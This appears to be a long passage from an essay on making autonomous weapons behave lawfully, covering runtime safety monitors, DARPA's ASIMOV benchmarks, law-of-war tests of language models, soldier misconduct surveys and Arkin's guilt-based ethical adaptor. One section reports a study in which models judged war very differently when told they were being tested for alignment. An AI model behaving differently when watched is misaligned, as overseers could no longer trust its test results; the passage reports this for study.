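The proof that the truck never crosses the line goes one step at a time. The truck starts where it can still stop, and the monitor allows only commands that leave it able to stop, so it can always stop. As with the chess program's legal moves, the proof does not depend on the learned part. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore don't have to repeat it when they retrain the controller. This would ease retesting under Directive 3000.09 for a weapon that keeps learning, at least for the limits a monitor can enforce.

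The guarantee holds only if the engineers know enough about the truck and its surroundings. If mud cuts the braking rate to 3, the truck needs almost 17 metres to stop, and a backup that starts braking at 13 metres will take it nearly 4 metres over the line. An error of 4 metres in the truck's position would also use up the margin. Engineers can allow for the worst mud and the largest position error, but the truck will then stop further away and get less done. The map must also show the line in the right place. *Certified Control* adds that engineers must isolate the monitor from the software it oversees, and that the property the monitor checks must be enough to ensure safety.

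The backup itself may be hard to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaced that verification with checks while the system runs. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16s occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

### Height above the ground and civilian status

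Since 2014, real F-16s have carried a monitor, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, that takes control when a crash into the ground is imminent. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As his instructor shouted over the radio for the third time for him to recover, the system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the dive's average rate, the aircraft would have hit the ground in little more than three seconds.

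A human was flying this aircraft, but the same kind of monitor could oversee a learned controller, since it only needs data on what the aircraft is doing. Height suits a monitor because it is a physical quantity. Software can compare the aircraft's position with a terrain map, and engineers can add their uncertainty, in feet, to the safety margin. The monitor also doesn't have to allow for the ground being disguised. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulling up is almost always the right response.

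For a weapon, the backup action is even simpler, because the weapon can just hold fire. Deciding when to switch to it is difficult. No instrument measures whether someone is a civilian, and engineers cannot allow for a mistake about a person's intentions by adding a 50-foot margin. Like the ethical governor, the monitor would depend on a classifier's labels.

A monitor can check perception with a different method or sensor. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the arrangement to perception instead of control and has the learned software and the safety software cooperate. A simple program might reliably confirm that something solid is in a truck's path, but it is much harder to write one that confirms whether the object is a combatant or a civilian.

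### A weapon that only refuses

Two Australian researchers, Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott, proposed "minimally just" AI as a more modest way to protect civilians. People would still choose the target. The weapon would only look for things it must not attack, such as a red cross or a person surrendering, and would call off the attack if it recognised one. They contrasted this with a "maximally just" machine that would make all the ethical decisions in an attack.

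The ethical governor holds fire unless the robot has identified a lawful target, whereas a minimally just weapon attacks unless it recognises something protected. If it misses something protected, the attack goes ahead, as it would have with an ordinary missile. This makes the proposal easier to defend than one that lets a machine choose targets.

Suppose an army makes 1,000 strikes and aims ten of them at protected sites by mistake. If the software recognises 80 percent of such sites, it prevents eight of the ten mistakes. If it also wrongly detects protected signs in 2 percent of the other strikes, it calls off about 20 lawful attacks. Many people would accept that trade-off, though a commander who keeps losing lawful targets may want to switch the software off. The benefit also depends on crews remaining careful. If they came to rely on the software and aimed 50 strikes at protected sites,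 ten would get through, as many as without the software. Researchers would need realistic trials to measure the two error rates, and experience with crews to learn whether they become careless.

The most obvious objection is that an enemy could paint red crosses on its ammunition lorries. Misusing the emblem is illegal, but an army that breaks other laws may break this one too. Soldiers must also respect the emblem and can be tricked in the same way, but they can become suspicious when rockets keep coming from a building marked as a hospital. If the other side responded by making its weapons ignore red crosses, real hospitals would lose their protection. An operator who could overrule the weapon could attack disguised lorries, but might also repeat the mistake the weapon was designed to prevent.

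### ASIMOV's attempt to measure ethical difficulty

Even a good filter needs testing in situations of varying ethical difficulty, but testers have no accepted scale for measuring it. DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) invited researchers to create one. ASIMOV's teams build benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests with a method of scoring, and do not build weapons or the software that controls them.

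DARPA modelled its benchmark on the readiness levels engineers use to describe how close a technology is to practical use. A team breaks down the Pentagon's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) into things testers can observe. It then generates artificial scenes as a camera, laser or radar would detect them, and runs existing targeting software on them. A tester might start with a tank in an open field, move it next to a house, cut the radio link and then have the tank's crew fake a surrender. The benchmark should rate how difficult each version is and give the software a readiness level under each principle.

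Testers would examine steps inside the software as well as its final decision. They might check whether it consulted a list of protected sites and evaluated another weapon. DARPA therefore required open or largely transparent software for the trials. An army that bought a closed commercial model might be unable to test it this way.

DARPA planned two phases of 12 months each, with targets for the benchmarks themselves:

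| Measure | Meaning | Phase 1 target | Phase 2 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of scenarios and software the benchmark can assess | 80 percent | 95 percent |
| Repeatability | Share of trials that return the correct level | 68 percent | 95 percent |
| Compactness | How far a team can cut the inputs while keeping 90 percent of the coverage | None | To be decided |

DARPA's worked example of repeatability measures only consistency. If 30 of 50 similar scenarios return the same score, repeatability is 60 percent, so a benchmark that gave every weapon the same grade would score 100 percent. The formal definition avoids this problem by requiring the correct level, but someone then has to decide the correct level of ethical difficulty. Using five separate ratings also leaves more room for error. If each rating is right 95 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all five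 will be right in only about 77 percent of trials.

DARPA conceded that artificial scenes cannot fully reproduce what real sensors detect. It wanted to measure how weapons reason about ethical situations, not how well they recognise objects, so a weapon could receive a high rating for its reasoning and still mistake a broom for a rifle.

In December 2024 DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven teams: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, SAAB, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. It said that each team was exploring a different approach and that together they would cover several theoretical frameworks, ways of quantifying ethics, and safety and assurance, but it did not specify which team was doing what. T. J. Klausutis, the programme manager, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

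The agency promised to make the work public and planned to open the eventual tools to anyone. The second phase was originally scheduled to finish around the end of 2026. It is unclear whether any team has met the targets, so although ASIMOV shows what the Pentagon wants to measure, it is so far weaker evidence that anyone can do so.

### Matching the judgment of a trusted medic

Some decisions have no agreed correct answer to score against. Experienced medics, for example, may disagree about which of two wounded people a medic should treat first. For such decisions, DARPA's In the Moment programme tries to match an automated system's choices to those of trusted human decision-makers.

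*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes a method of this kind. Researchers interviewed triage experts and drew on earlier studies to identify attributes that affect people's decisions. They wrote scenarios, each with background, a question and several possible answers, and labelled answers as high or low on an attribute. A cautious medic, for example, would choose the answers labelled high on risk aversion. The researchers gave a language model a target, such as high risk aversion, and counted its answer as correct if it matched the target.

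The six attributes are following protocol, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert (treating people according to what they deserve) and utilitarianism. If each can be high or low, there are 64 possible profiles, but the scenarios test one attribute at a time. A model could match a medic on each attribute separately and still choose differently when the medic has to balance risk aversion against fairness.

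*ALIGN* (2025) demonstrates the effect on a case with two injured people, a thief and someone who had tried to stop him. When the researchers set the target to high moral desert, the model gave priority to the person who had intervened, citing his greater "moral merit". This shows that instructions can change a model's priorities in the intended direction, but not how often they do so or whether medics would trust the result.

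A system that copies human preferences may also copy unlawful ones. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated. A model that matched a medic with strong views about who deserves care might put its own side's soldiers ahead of more badly wounded prisoners. Designers would need to restrict the system to copying preferences that the law permits.

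*Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025), part of the same programme, applied the approach outside triage. Someone might eventually use the approach to judge proportionality, by matching a weapon's decisions to those of respected commanders, but the weapon would repeat the commanders' mistakes. Even a perfect match would only make it as good as those commanders, and Lin and colleagues wanted robots to do better than soldiers.

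### Asking language models about the laws of war

The laws of war do have settled answers to many questions, and since 2025 researchers have tested whether language models' responses agree with them. The easiest tests use requests that are obviously illegal. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which Mavi and colleagues gave eight models 322 prompts that asked for help with violations, such as targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90 percent of the time, and the best refused more than 98 percent. A model that does well on these tests may still approve an unlawful attack described in ordinary military language.

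*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers less obvious cases, with 519 multiple-choice questions based on the Pentagon's law of war manual, a Marine Corps course on rules of engagement and an ethics regulation. The US Office of Naval Research, which had paid for the Cal Poly study in 2008, supported the work. The results list 20 models, with average accuracy from 81.1 percent for Mistral 7B to 95.4 percent for Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o. Each question has three options, so guessing would average about 33 percent.

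The questions limit what these scores show. In one, an attack on a significant target is likely to kill 15 civilians, and the correct answer is that it may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. A model can choose this answer by recognising the rule, without assessing whether 15 deaths would be excessive. Another question is about how quickly an ethics official should respond to a request about a senior officer's financial disclosure. Models did worse in the categories that required more judgment, such as moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees. Johns and colleagues warn that a high score does not show readiness for autonomous use.

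In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) required models to recommend a course of action in 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. They calculated how often each model's recommendations complied with the law when there was an opportunity to break it. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 92.0 percent, and Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, did worst, at 31.0 percent. Disproportionate force accounted for 38 percent of the violations and attacks on protected sites for 27 percent.

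Even 92 percent compliance is low for a system that makes many decisions. If the errors are independent, such a model has about a 57 percent chance of recommending at least one violation in ten opportunities.

A robot that has lost its radio link may have to run a small model on its own hardware, often compressed so that it needs less memory. Li and colleagues ran three small models on a laptop and found that compression made them much less likely to comply:

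| Model | Compliance at 16-bit precision | Compliance at 4-bit precision | Average time per decision at 4-bit precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5 percent | 14.5 percent | 20.3 seconds |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0 percent | 12.0 percent | 18.4 seconds |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0 percent | 7.5 percent | 17.1 seconds |

Compression is therefore another change after which an army would have to test a model again.

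There are two reasons for some caution about these percentages. The three models that graded the answers, using checklists written by experts in military law, were also among the nine under test, and they finished first, second and fourth. Li and colleagues also say they ran the tests in January and February 2026, which was before OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, one of the nine. The large gap between big and small models probably matters more than the exact scores.

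Testers can sometimes find errors without agreeing on the right answer. *Poli-Bias* (2026) swaps the countries in a scenario and compares a model's legal analyses. In one example, a model condemned the use of child soldiers in almost the same words whether Armenia or Azerbaijan was the aggressor. If its verdict had changed with the country, at least one of the verdicts would have been wrong.

### What a score says about an untested situation

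The monitor on the robot truck works at lines that nobody has tested, because the proof covers every combination of starting distance and speed from which the truck can stop. A benchmark score has no such proof, so a tester applying it to a new situation needs a reason to think the model will succeed there for the same reasons it succeeded in the test.

That reason is often weak when a test supplies facts that a robot would have to discover. In a question about a "surrendering soldier", the surrender is given. The models in the Vals AI tests had to identify it from images, and some got it wrong.

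Drinkall acknowledged that giving the models so many strike options in his simulated air conflicts may have made them more aggressive. His figures are therefore a poor estimate of how often any of these models would choose to attack a hospital if used in a real command centre.

Models may also behave differently when told they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, from 0 to 100. He varied the forecasts of success, public support, casualties and cost, and collected 12,800 answers. For half of them, he added one sentence to the prompt telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. With that sentence, average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for every model.

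The sentence also changed which factor influenced the answers most. Without it, the chance of success had the most influence in 17 of the 20 models, whereas civilian casualties had the most influence in 12 when it was included. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support, as the weight they gave to civilian deaths showed no clear overall increase. Chupilkin did not test the laws of war, and he does not claim that the models were deceptive. But his results suggest that a model could get a reassuring score on a test that is obviously about ethics and then apply different priorities when a commander asks for a plan.

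Testers could reduce this problem by disguising some tests as routine work and comparing the results. They could also measure how well a benchmark predicts performance on categories it leaves out, for example by choosing the best model on 11 of ARMOR's 12 categories and then testing it on the twelfth. If a model does well on weapons orders but badly on detainees, its average score is a poor guide to any category the benchmark lacks.

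## Does emotion improve or worsen conduct in combat? Surveys and psychology

The case for robots without emotion starts with the crimes people commit in war. A frightened soldier may shoot at a car that fails to slow down, and an angry one may take revenge for a dead friend. At Haditha, in Iraq, US Marines killed 24 civilians in November 2005 after a roadside bomb killed one of their own. Lin and colleagues thought robots had an advantage because they feel no fear, stress or vengeance. A robot also has no life to protect, so it can hold fire until it has better evidence, even if the delay lets an enemy destroy it. The strength of this case depends on how much misconduct emotion causes and how much it prevents.

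### What troops in Iraq reported

The figure of about 10 percent that Lin and colleagues cited for soldiers' misconduct comes from the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), mainly a study of mental health. The team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines between August and October 2006 and asked about ethical conduct for the first time, according to an Army news release, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007).

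"Mistreating" included unnecessarily damaging Iraqi property and unnecessarily hitting or kicking someone. *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007) adds theft to the definition. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) lists the soldiers' answers separately: 13 percent said they had damaged property, 6 percent had hit or kicked someone, and 37 percent had insulted or cursed at non-combatants. None of these questions was about killing, and a soldier who breaks down a door in anger may never shoot a civilian, so the survey is a poor guide to the crimes an armed robot might prevent.

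The 10 percent figure may also be too low. The 173 soldiers who admitted damaging property make up almost 10 percent of all 1,767 troops, and that count excludes Marines and soldiers who hit people but damaged no property. The Army may have adjusted the published figure for differences between groups.

Harben reports that troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as those with low levels. The same was true of troops who had seen a lot of combat and of those who screened positive for a mental health problem. This supports the case against emotion, but less strongly than it seems to. Suppose half the troops were in the angry group, and anger caused the whole difference. If the calmer half committed 100 acts of mistreatment, the angry half would commit 200, and calming them would prevent 100 of the 300, leaving two thirds. A machine with no anger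 might do better than the calmer troops, who presumably felt some, but the survey cannot show by how much.

Anger may not have caused the whole difference either. Troops who fight more have more reasons to be angry, and they probably also meet more civilians in tense situations. Wilk, Bliese and colleagues (2013), in *Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War*, tried to separate these influences. Aggression was most strongly associated with unethical conduct (a coefficient of 0.30), compared with 0.14 for witnessing atrocities, 0.13 for fighting and 0.04 for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). But hitting a civilian is itself an aggressive act, so some association between aggression and misconduct is almost true by definition.

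The troops' attitudes were worse than their reported behaviour. Wood reports that only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of Marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect, and more than a third of each group would allow torture to save a comrade's life. Gale Pollock, the acting surgeon general, said that troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them, and she credited good leadership. Some troops admitted mistreating people, which is a reason to doubt that none had acted on these thoughts, although leadership may well have kept the number down.

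Self-reports probably understate misconduct, since soldiers may not want to admit hitting someone, even anonymously. Soldiers also decided for themselves what was "necessary". The percentages are shares of soldiers, but testers would want a robot's error rate per decision. If a typical soldier met 500 civilians and 6 percent of soldiers hit one of them once, the rate would be about one in 8,300 encounters. By the rule of three, testers would need about 25,000 encounters without a failure to show that a robot did as well.

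### Training soldiers instead of replacing them

When the Army repeated the survey in 2007, misconduct was about as common. The general in charge of US forces in central Iraq then ordered ethics training for everyone under his command. Senior leaders taught their immediate subordinates, who taught theirs, and so on down to small groups of soldiers who had fought together. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, leaders showed clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* to start discussions, for example about how to tell whether a child is a combatant.

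Warner and colleagues compared random samples from one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. In August 2007, three to four months into a 15-month deployment, 397 soldiers responded. About three months after the training, the researchers selected another 500 soldiers, and 421 took part.

| What soldiers reported | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed at non-combatants | 29.7 percent | 20.7 percent |
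| Damaged or destroyed property unnecessarily | 13.6 percent | 5.0 percent |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6.1 percent | 3.3 percent |
| Saw a unit member mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6 percent | 2.9 percent |
| Would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 41.6 percent | 64.4 percent |

These are large improvements for about an hour of discussion, though the fall in hitting and kicking was small enough to be due to chance. The study had no untrained brigade for comparison. Warner and colleagues argued that time alone was unlikely to explain the results, because in the wider 2007 survey soldiers who had been in Iraq longer behaved worse.

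Less combat could also explain the drop in reported misconduct. Warner and colleagues asked soldiers about misconduct over the last three months but about combat during the deployment. In both samples, about half the soldiers said an enemy had attacked or ambushed them, even though the second sample had been in Iraq much longer. If the soldiers were counting from the start of the deployment, the later months must have been fairly quiet, which could have reduced misconduct. The training may also have taught soldiers which answers their leaders wanted. Warner and colleagues thought this unlikely because both surveys were anonymous, but the training could still have changed what soldiers thought they ought to say.

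In the second sample, soldiers with PTSD symptoms had about four times the odds of damaging property or hitting someone, but the difference disappeared once Warner and colleagues accounted for combat exposure and other factors. Only 28 soldiers had admitted either kind of mistreatment, too few to rule out an effect of PTSD. Each extra point on a 45-point scale of combat exposure raised the odds by about 7 percent, so ten extra points nearly doubled them (1.07¹⁰ ≈ 1.97). Warner and colleagues connected the effect of combat with veterans' accounts of uncontrollable rage after losing a friend, but they did not measure rage.

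Lin and colleagues would judge robots against soldiers, and the study suggests that training can improve soldiers' conduct within months. A robot that behaves better than untrained soldiers might therefore behave no better than trained ones. The training could probably improve too. Thompson and Jetly propose adding ethical scenarios to intense field exercises, so that soldiers practise these decisions under stress similar to that of combat.

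### Whether compassion holds soldiers back

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argues the opposite, that fully autonomous weapons would inherently lack human qualities, such as compassion, that help prevent the killing of civilians. Compassion may help a soldier understand people and recognise that a woman running towards a checkpoint is a mother chasing her child. It may also make him unwilling to kill even under orders, for example if a government tells its army to fire on protesters.

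The best-known evidence that soldiers are reluctant to kill comes from S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian in the Second World War. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), he claimed that only about 15 to 25 percent of infantrymen who could have fired at the enemy did so. He said he learned this from group interviews after battles, and thought one reason was that the men had grown up believing it was wrong to kill. In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller reported that Marshall's surviving notebooks contained no sign of such statistics. An officer who attended many of the interviews did not remember Marshall asking who had fired.

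Marshall's percentages are therefore unreliable. Even an accurate count would not show why the men held fire, since a soldier may see no target or may not want to reveal his position. Reluctance to shoot an armed enemy is also different from compassion for civilians, and soldiers who are very reluctant to shoot could still treat villagers badly.

Warner and colleagues' survey provides a little more direct evidence. Before the training, 34 of the 397 soldiers had seen a unit member mistreat a non-combatant, and 20 said they had stopped someone from doing so. They may have acted out of compassion, discipline or fear of a court-martial, but an army that replaced a whole squad with robots would lose them along with the soldiers they restrained. Soldiers were an unreliable check on each other, though, because only 36 percent said they would report a unit member for mistreating a non-combatant.

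### Moral judgment without normal emotion

Psychologists have studied moral judgment in people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps process emotion. They often use the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing several people is to push a large man into its path. According to the review *How does morality work in the brain?*, Michael Koenigs and colleagues found in 2007 that patients with this damage were more likely than other people to approve of such actions. The experiment had only six patients, according to *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of research in the area.

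*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of brain-damage studies, concludes that these patients usually answer moral dilemmas as other people do unless the choice involves seriously harming someone with their own hands. In those cases they decide faster and sweat less, which suggests weaker emotion. They also tend to judge an action by its outcome and neglect what the person intended.

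According to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, healthy people whose skin responds more strongly to such dilemmas are less willing to endorse harm for the greater good. The patients lack this response before they endorse harm.

This gives the compassion argument some support. The laws of war forbid deliberately killing a civilian to save several others, and normal emotion seems to push people towards the same answer. But proportionality requires a commander to accept some civilian deaths if the military advantage is great enough. Someone who could not bear to harm anyone would also judge those cases badly, so more emotion would not always bring a person closer to the law.

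A later study, *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016), tested patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is best known for its role in memory. These patients approved of harming one person to save others less often than healthy people did, and skin measurements showed that they were more emotionally aroused. That fits the idea that emotion discourages harm, but it also means that other parts of the brain affect these judgments. *Moral reasoning, moral decision‐making, and empathy in Korsakoff’s syndrome* reports that some studies of people with brain injuries have found no preference for harming one person to save many, only weaker reasons for their moral decisions. In all these experiments, people judged actions in a story, and what they approve of there may differ from what they would do in combat.

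### Why a robot differs from a calm soldier or a patient

The patients do have emotions, so they are a poor guide to how an emotionless robot would behave. The review that describes their missing skin response also reports that damage to this part of the brain can make people more reactive to events around them, as well as emotionally blunted. Nobody has studied a group of people who feel compassion but not anger, or who feel neither.

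A robot also doesn't need emotion to refuse to push the man. Arkin's ethical governor has no feelings, yet it blocks any attack that breaks a coded prohibition, however many lives the attack might save. If its designers had programmed it to minimise total deaths instead, it would push him. Evolution and upbringing shape how a person weighs prohibitions against lives saved, and damage to one part of the brain changes that balance, whereas a robot's balance depends on the rules its designers wrote or the behaviour they rewarded.

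For the same reason, removing anger from a machine does not guarantee restraint. The language models in the simulated nuclear crises escalated without being angry. Designers could also create something that works like fear. If they program a robot to protect itself because it is expensive, it may shoot early at anything that approaches, as a frightened soldier would. People also still set the limits. A commander who is furious after a bomb has killed several of his troops could lower the certainty a robot needs before it fires, and that lower threshold would then apply to everyone the robot met.

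Compassion may be harder to do without, because it helps people notice things. Lin and colleagues wrote that emotions supply information people use in moral judgment. A soldier who feels uneasy about a target may look again before he can say what is wrong. A robot would need some other way to detect that a scene does not fit the label assigned to it.

### Which emotions people want in a military robot

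As part of Arkin's Army project, Moshkina and Arkin also surveyed the opinions of roboticists, policymakers, people with military experience and the general public online in 2007, as reported in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*. They advertised the survey in robotics newsletters, at conferences, on internet discussion groups and through articles in magazines such as *The Economist* and *Der Spiegel*. They also wrote to 268 politicians in Georgia and Oregon, and 13 responded.

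Moshkina and Arkin obtained 430 usable responses. Of the respondents, 234 had experience in robotics research, 127 in the military and 69 in policymaking, with some overlap, and 116 had none of these. Moshkina and Arkin acknowledged that the participants had selected themselves and did not represent the wider population. Most of the "policymakers" cannot have been the politicians they wrote to, because so few of those politicians replied. Among the 87 people whose answers were incomplete, the largest group stopped when the questions turned to the roles and situations in which robots might be used. Moshkina and Arkin thought these people were probably uncomfortable with the subject, so the results may overstate how acceptable lethal robots were.

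Of the participants, 51 percent accepted autonomous robots in military roles such as reconnaissance and guard duty, but only 33 percent accepted them when the question mentioned taking human life. The figures for human soldiers were 85 and 68 percent. Two thirds wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, a stricter test than Lin and colleagues proposed. In a separate analysis, Moshkina and Arkin found that the roboticists raised in the United States were more willing than those raised elsewhere to use either soldiers or robots in these roles.

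Participants rated each party's responsibility separately. If an autonomous robot killed someone by mistake, 77 percent would hold senior military authorities significantly responsible, 71 percent the designer, 58 percent politicians and 41 percent the robot itself. If a soldier had been controlling the robot, 89 percent would blame the soldier and 18 percent the robot. People apparently shift some of the blame to the machine as human control decreases, although this does not establish that a machine can deserve blame.

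Moshkina and Arkin also asked whether particular emotions might benefit an ethical military robot. The table shows the percentage of each group that agreed.

| Emotion | All | Roboticists | Military | Policymakers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | 59 | 59 | 50 | 58 | 65 |
| Guilt | 49 | 49 | 40 | 42 | 54 |
| Fear | 36 | 39 | 36 | 39 | 29 |
| Happiness | 28 | 31 | 26 | 28 | 22 |
| Anger | 11 | 12 | 10 | 13 | 6 |

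Every group ranked sympathy first and anger last. Participants with military experience, who were the most likely to know how emotion affects people in combat, were less enthusiastic about sympathy and guilt than the others. These answers are evidence of what people hope for, but people who have never seen a robot with simulated sympathy cannot know whether it would spare civilians.

Newer polling has concentrated on whether such weapons should exist. In late 2020, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots paid the polling company Ipsos to survey adults in 28 countries, and 61 percent opposed using autonomous weapons in war. Two thirds of the opponents said machines should not be allowed to kill, a moral objection that better software or simulated feelings would not answer. The sponsor campaigns against these weapons, but the poll's sample was much broader than Moshkina and Arkin's.

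### Removing emotion or imitating it

The evidence is a reason to keep anger out of decisions to shoot, but replacing soldiers with robots is only one way to do that. An army can also train soldiers, rest them and withdraw units whose soldiers have just lost friends. These measures would not remove the soldiers who stop their comrades from abusing people.

There is even less evidence for giving robots simulated emotions. In people, sympathy depends on recognising that someone is helpless or afraid, and a robot that missed those signs would have nothing to trigger its simulated sympathy. If the robot did recognise them, a rule to hold fire might protect the person just as well and would be easier for engineers to check. Designers would therefore need to show that an artificial emotion prevents attacks that a simple rule would allow.

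## A robot that simulates guilt: the ethical adaptor

Ronald Arkin's team at Georgia Tech built one artificial emotion, guilt, into its military software. The ethical governor checks an attack before the robot fires, and the ethical adaptor responds afterwards if the attack did more damage than the robot had estimated. Arkin and Patrick Ulam presented a prototype in *An ethical adaptor* (2009). The prototype tracks guilt as a number, and as that number rises the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive.

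Arkin, Ulam and Wagner explained in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* that they chose guilt because psychologists associate it with constructive change. Unlike shame, which concerns the whole person, guilt concerns a particular act. A driver who feels guilty about speeding past a school can slow down the next day without deciding that he is a bad man. The team conceded that little is known about how guilt produces ethical behaviour in people.

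### The formula

The mathematics comes from two psychologists, Dirk Smits and Paul De Boeck, who asked 270 high school students how they would react to ten situations that might make them feel guilty. In their model, the probability P that a person feels guilty satisfies

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a(β − θ).

Here β is the power of the situation to cause guilt, θ is the person's guilt threshold, and a is a weight for the situation. If β equals θ, the probability is 50 percent. If β is one unit higher than θ and a is 1, the probability is about 73 percent.

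The adaptor keeps the right-hand side but treats it as an amount of guilt, not as a way to calculate a probability:

guilt added = a(β − θ), where β = σ₁β₁ + σ₂β₂ + σ₃β₃ + σ₄β₄ + τ.

- **β₁ to β₄** measure the harm done by one attack. They are friendly casualties, non-combatant casualties, non-combatant casualties beyond what the target's military necessity allows, and damage to civilian buildings beyond what it allows.
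- **σ₁ to σ₄** are the weights of those four kinds of harm.
- **τ** is an amount that comes from the operator, whose criticism can also raise the robot's guilt.
- **θ** is a threshold that people set for each robot before the mission. A higher threshold means less guilt for the same harm.
- **a** is a scaling factor between 0 and 1, which is lower for more important missions.

The research on people gives little support to the robot's version of guilt. In the students' answers, guilt depended on the sense of having broken a norm, worry about the act and a wish to make amends. Arkin's team replaced these with counts of casualties and damage, keeping little more than the form of the equation.

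### From an attack to a disabled weapon

Before an attack, the governor estimates the collateral damage. Afterward, the robot makes a second estimate using its own sensors, reports from commanders on the ground and any other intelligence. For each type of damage, the adaptor subtracts the first estimate from the second and adds guilt if the difference is larger than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of zero for non-combatant casualties, a single unexpected death adds guilt.

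The adaptor then compares the total with a limit for each class of weapon. Weapons in a class have similar destructive power, and more destructive classes have lower limits. When the total passes a class's limit, the robot can't use those weapons for the rest of the mission. At the maximum total, it can't use any weapons but can still do other work, such as reconnaissance.

The guilt total cannot fall during a mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor. Arkin and colleagues suggested that an operator who did so would have to accept responsibility explicitly and submit to an external review. Without an override, a disarmed robot stays disarmed until people have reviewed its performance after the mission.

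### Two attacks in simulation

The team demonstrated the adaptor on a simulated unmanned helicopter that patrolled between two zones where it had orders to attack enemy fighters. The helicopter carried guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun, each in a separate class. The maximum guilt was 100. The mission had medium military necessity, which made the scaling factor 0.75.

In the first zone, the helicopter bombed an enemy unit after estimating that the strike would kill no non-combatants and cause no excessive damage to buildings. Ground troops then found two dead non-combatants, and the helicopter's sensors showed a badly damaged civilian building. The adaptor counted each error as an underestimate of one level, from no damage to low damage.

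| Kind of harm | Weight | Amount | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | Infinite | 0 | 0 |
| Non-combatant casualties | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Non-combatant casualties beyond the allowed level | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Building damage beyond the allowed level | 25 | 1 | 25 |

The products added up to 77. In this example θ and τ played no part, so the guilt added was 0.75 × 77, or 57.75. This was above the limit for bombs, so the helicopter could no longer use them. It continued the patrol with its missiles and gun.

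In the second zone, the helicopter attacked with Hellfires and again killed non-combatants it had not expected to kill. Guilt rose from 57.75 to the maximum of 100, and the adaptor disabled everything. This attack must have added at least 42.25 points. If the helicopter had again underestimated casualties by one level and damaged no buildings, it would have had to kill at least seven people to add that much, since 0.75 × (50 + 7) is 42.75. Six deaths would have brought the total to 99.75.

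Arkin and colleagues called the numbers arbitrary placeholders and the prototype a proof of concept, so the weights are not their opinion of what a life is worth. The calculation still shows that the design responds mainly to damage the robot did not predict. If six deaths had still counted as low damage in the first attack, the four additional deaths would have added only three points of guilt, raising it from 57.75 to 60.75. If the helicopter had predicted the casualties correctly and the governor had approved them, the comparison that triggers guilt would have found no difference.

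The scaling factor is harder to defend. The harm in the first attack would have added 77 points on a mission of low necessity and 38.5 on one of high necessity. A helicopter on a high-necessity mission could therefore make the same mistake twice and still have a weapon left. The formula already allows for the greater civilian harm that proportionality permits for a more valuable target, because it counts only the harm beyond the permitted level. A wrong estimate is as good a reason to distrust the robot's next estimate on an important mission as on any other.

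### Acting after the harm

In *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, LaGrandeur (2015) objected that software of this kind activates only after an atrocity. He also doubted that a robot could learn much from one atrocity, because few battlefield situations are identical. He asked how many a robot would have to commit before it could avoid all the others.

His first objection is right, so the adaptor cannot replace the checks that come before an attack. It could still prevent a robot from repeating a mistake all day. If an enemy changes its uniforms and the robot's classifier starts to fail, an adaptor with the simulated settings might stop the robot after two bad attacks instead of 20. The benefit is smaller for a large force, because each robot keeps its own total. Twenty robots with the same faulty software could each kill two people before any of them lost its bombs,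 unless engineers connected their adaptors.

LaGrandeur's doubt about learning applies better to a part of the design that the team had not built. In that part, the robot would reflect after a mission on what had caused its guilt, and people might then add new prohibitions to the governor. The working prototype took away the bombs whatever the next target looked like, without trying to recognise similar situations. LaGrandeur also criticised reducing guilt to a true-or-false variable, but the prototype's guilt had degrees.

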